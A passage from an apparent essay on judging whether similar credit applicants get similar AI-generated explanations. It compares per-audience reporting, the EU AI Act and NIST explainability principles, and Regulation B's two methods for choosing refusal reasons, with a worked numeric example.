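The third option is to keep the judgements separate and report a result for each audience. In the original credit example, the explanations for x and y were 0.57 apart. With L = 1, that pair passes for the officer and the regulator, whose limit is 0.7, and fails for the developer and the applicant. The failure for the applicant shows that y may wrongly pass the bank's reasons on to the friend, not that the explainer is wrong. The lender can prevent this by stating in the letter that the missed payment made the difference.

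Separate reports require more ratings and don't produce a single pass mark. They also let a lender advertise whichever result looks best, unless someone outside the company decides beforehand which audiences count for which use. The applicant's report should matter most for a refusal letter, because the letter is addressed to the applicant, and the regulator's report should matter most for a discrimination audit.

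### What rules on explanations ask for

Two prominent texts on explanations do not require that similar cases receive similar explanations, so neither defines "similar". Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, calls for systems to supply explanations that their audience can understand and that reflect how the system works, and to operate only within the limits of their knowledge. Other laws and supervisory guidance may be more specific.

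US credit law comes closer, because it describes a comparison. Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. When a lender uses a scoring system, the regulation's official commentary accepts various ways of choosing those reasons and describes two. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

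Suppose a refused applicant scores 20 points for income and 25 for payment history. Applicants who only just passed average 40 and 35, so income is the main reason for refusal, with a gap of 20 points against 10. All applicants average 30 and 45, which makes payment history the main reason by the same margin. The commentary lets the lender use either comparison to choose reasons, but it doesn't define when two refused applicants are similar enough to deserve the same reasons.
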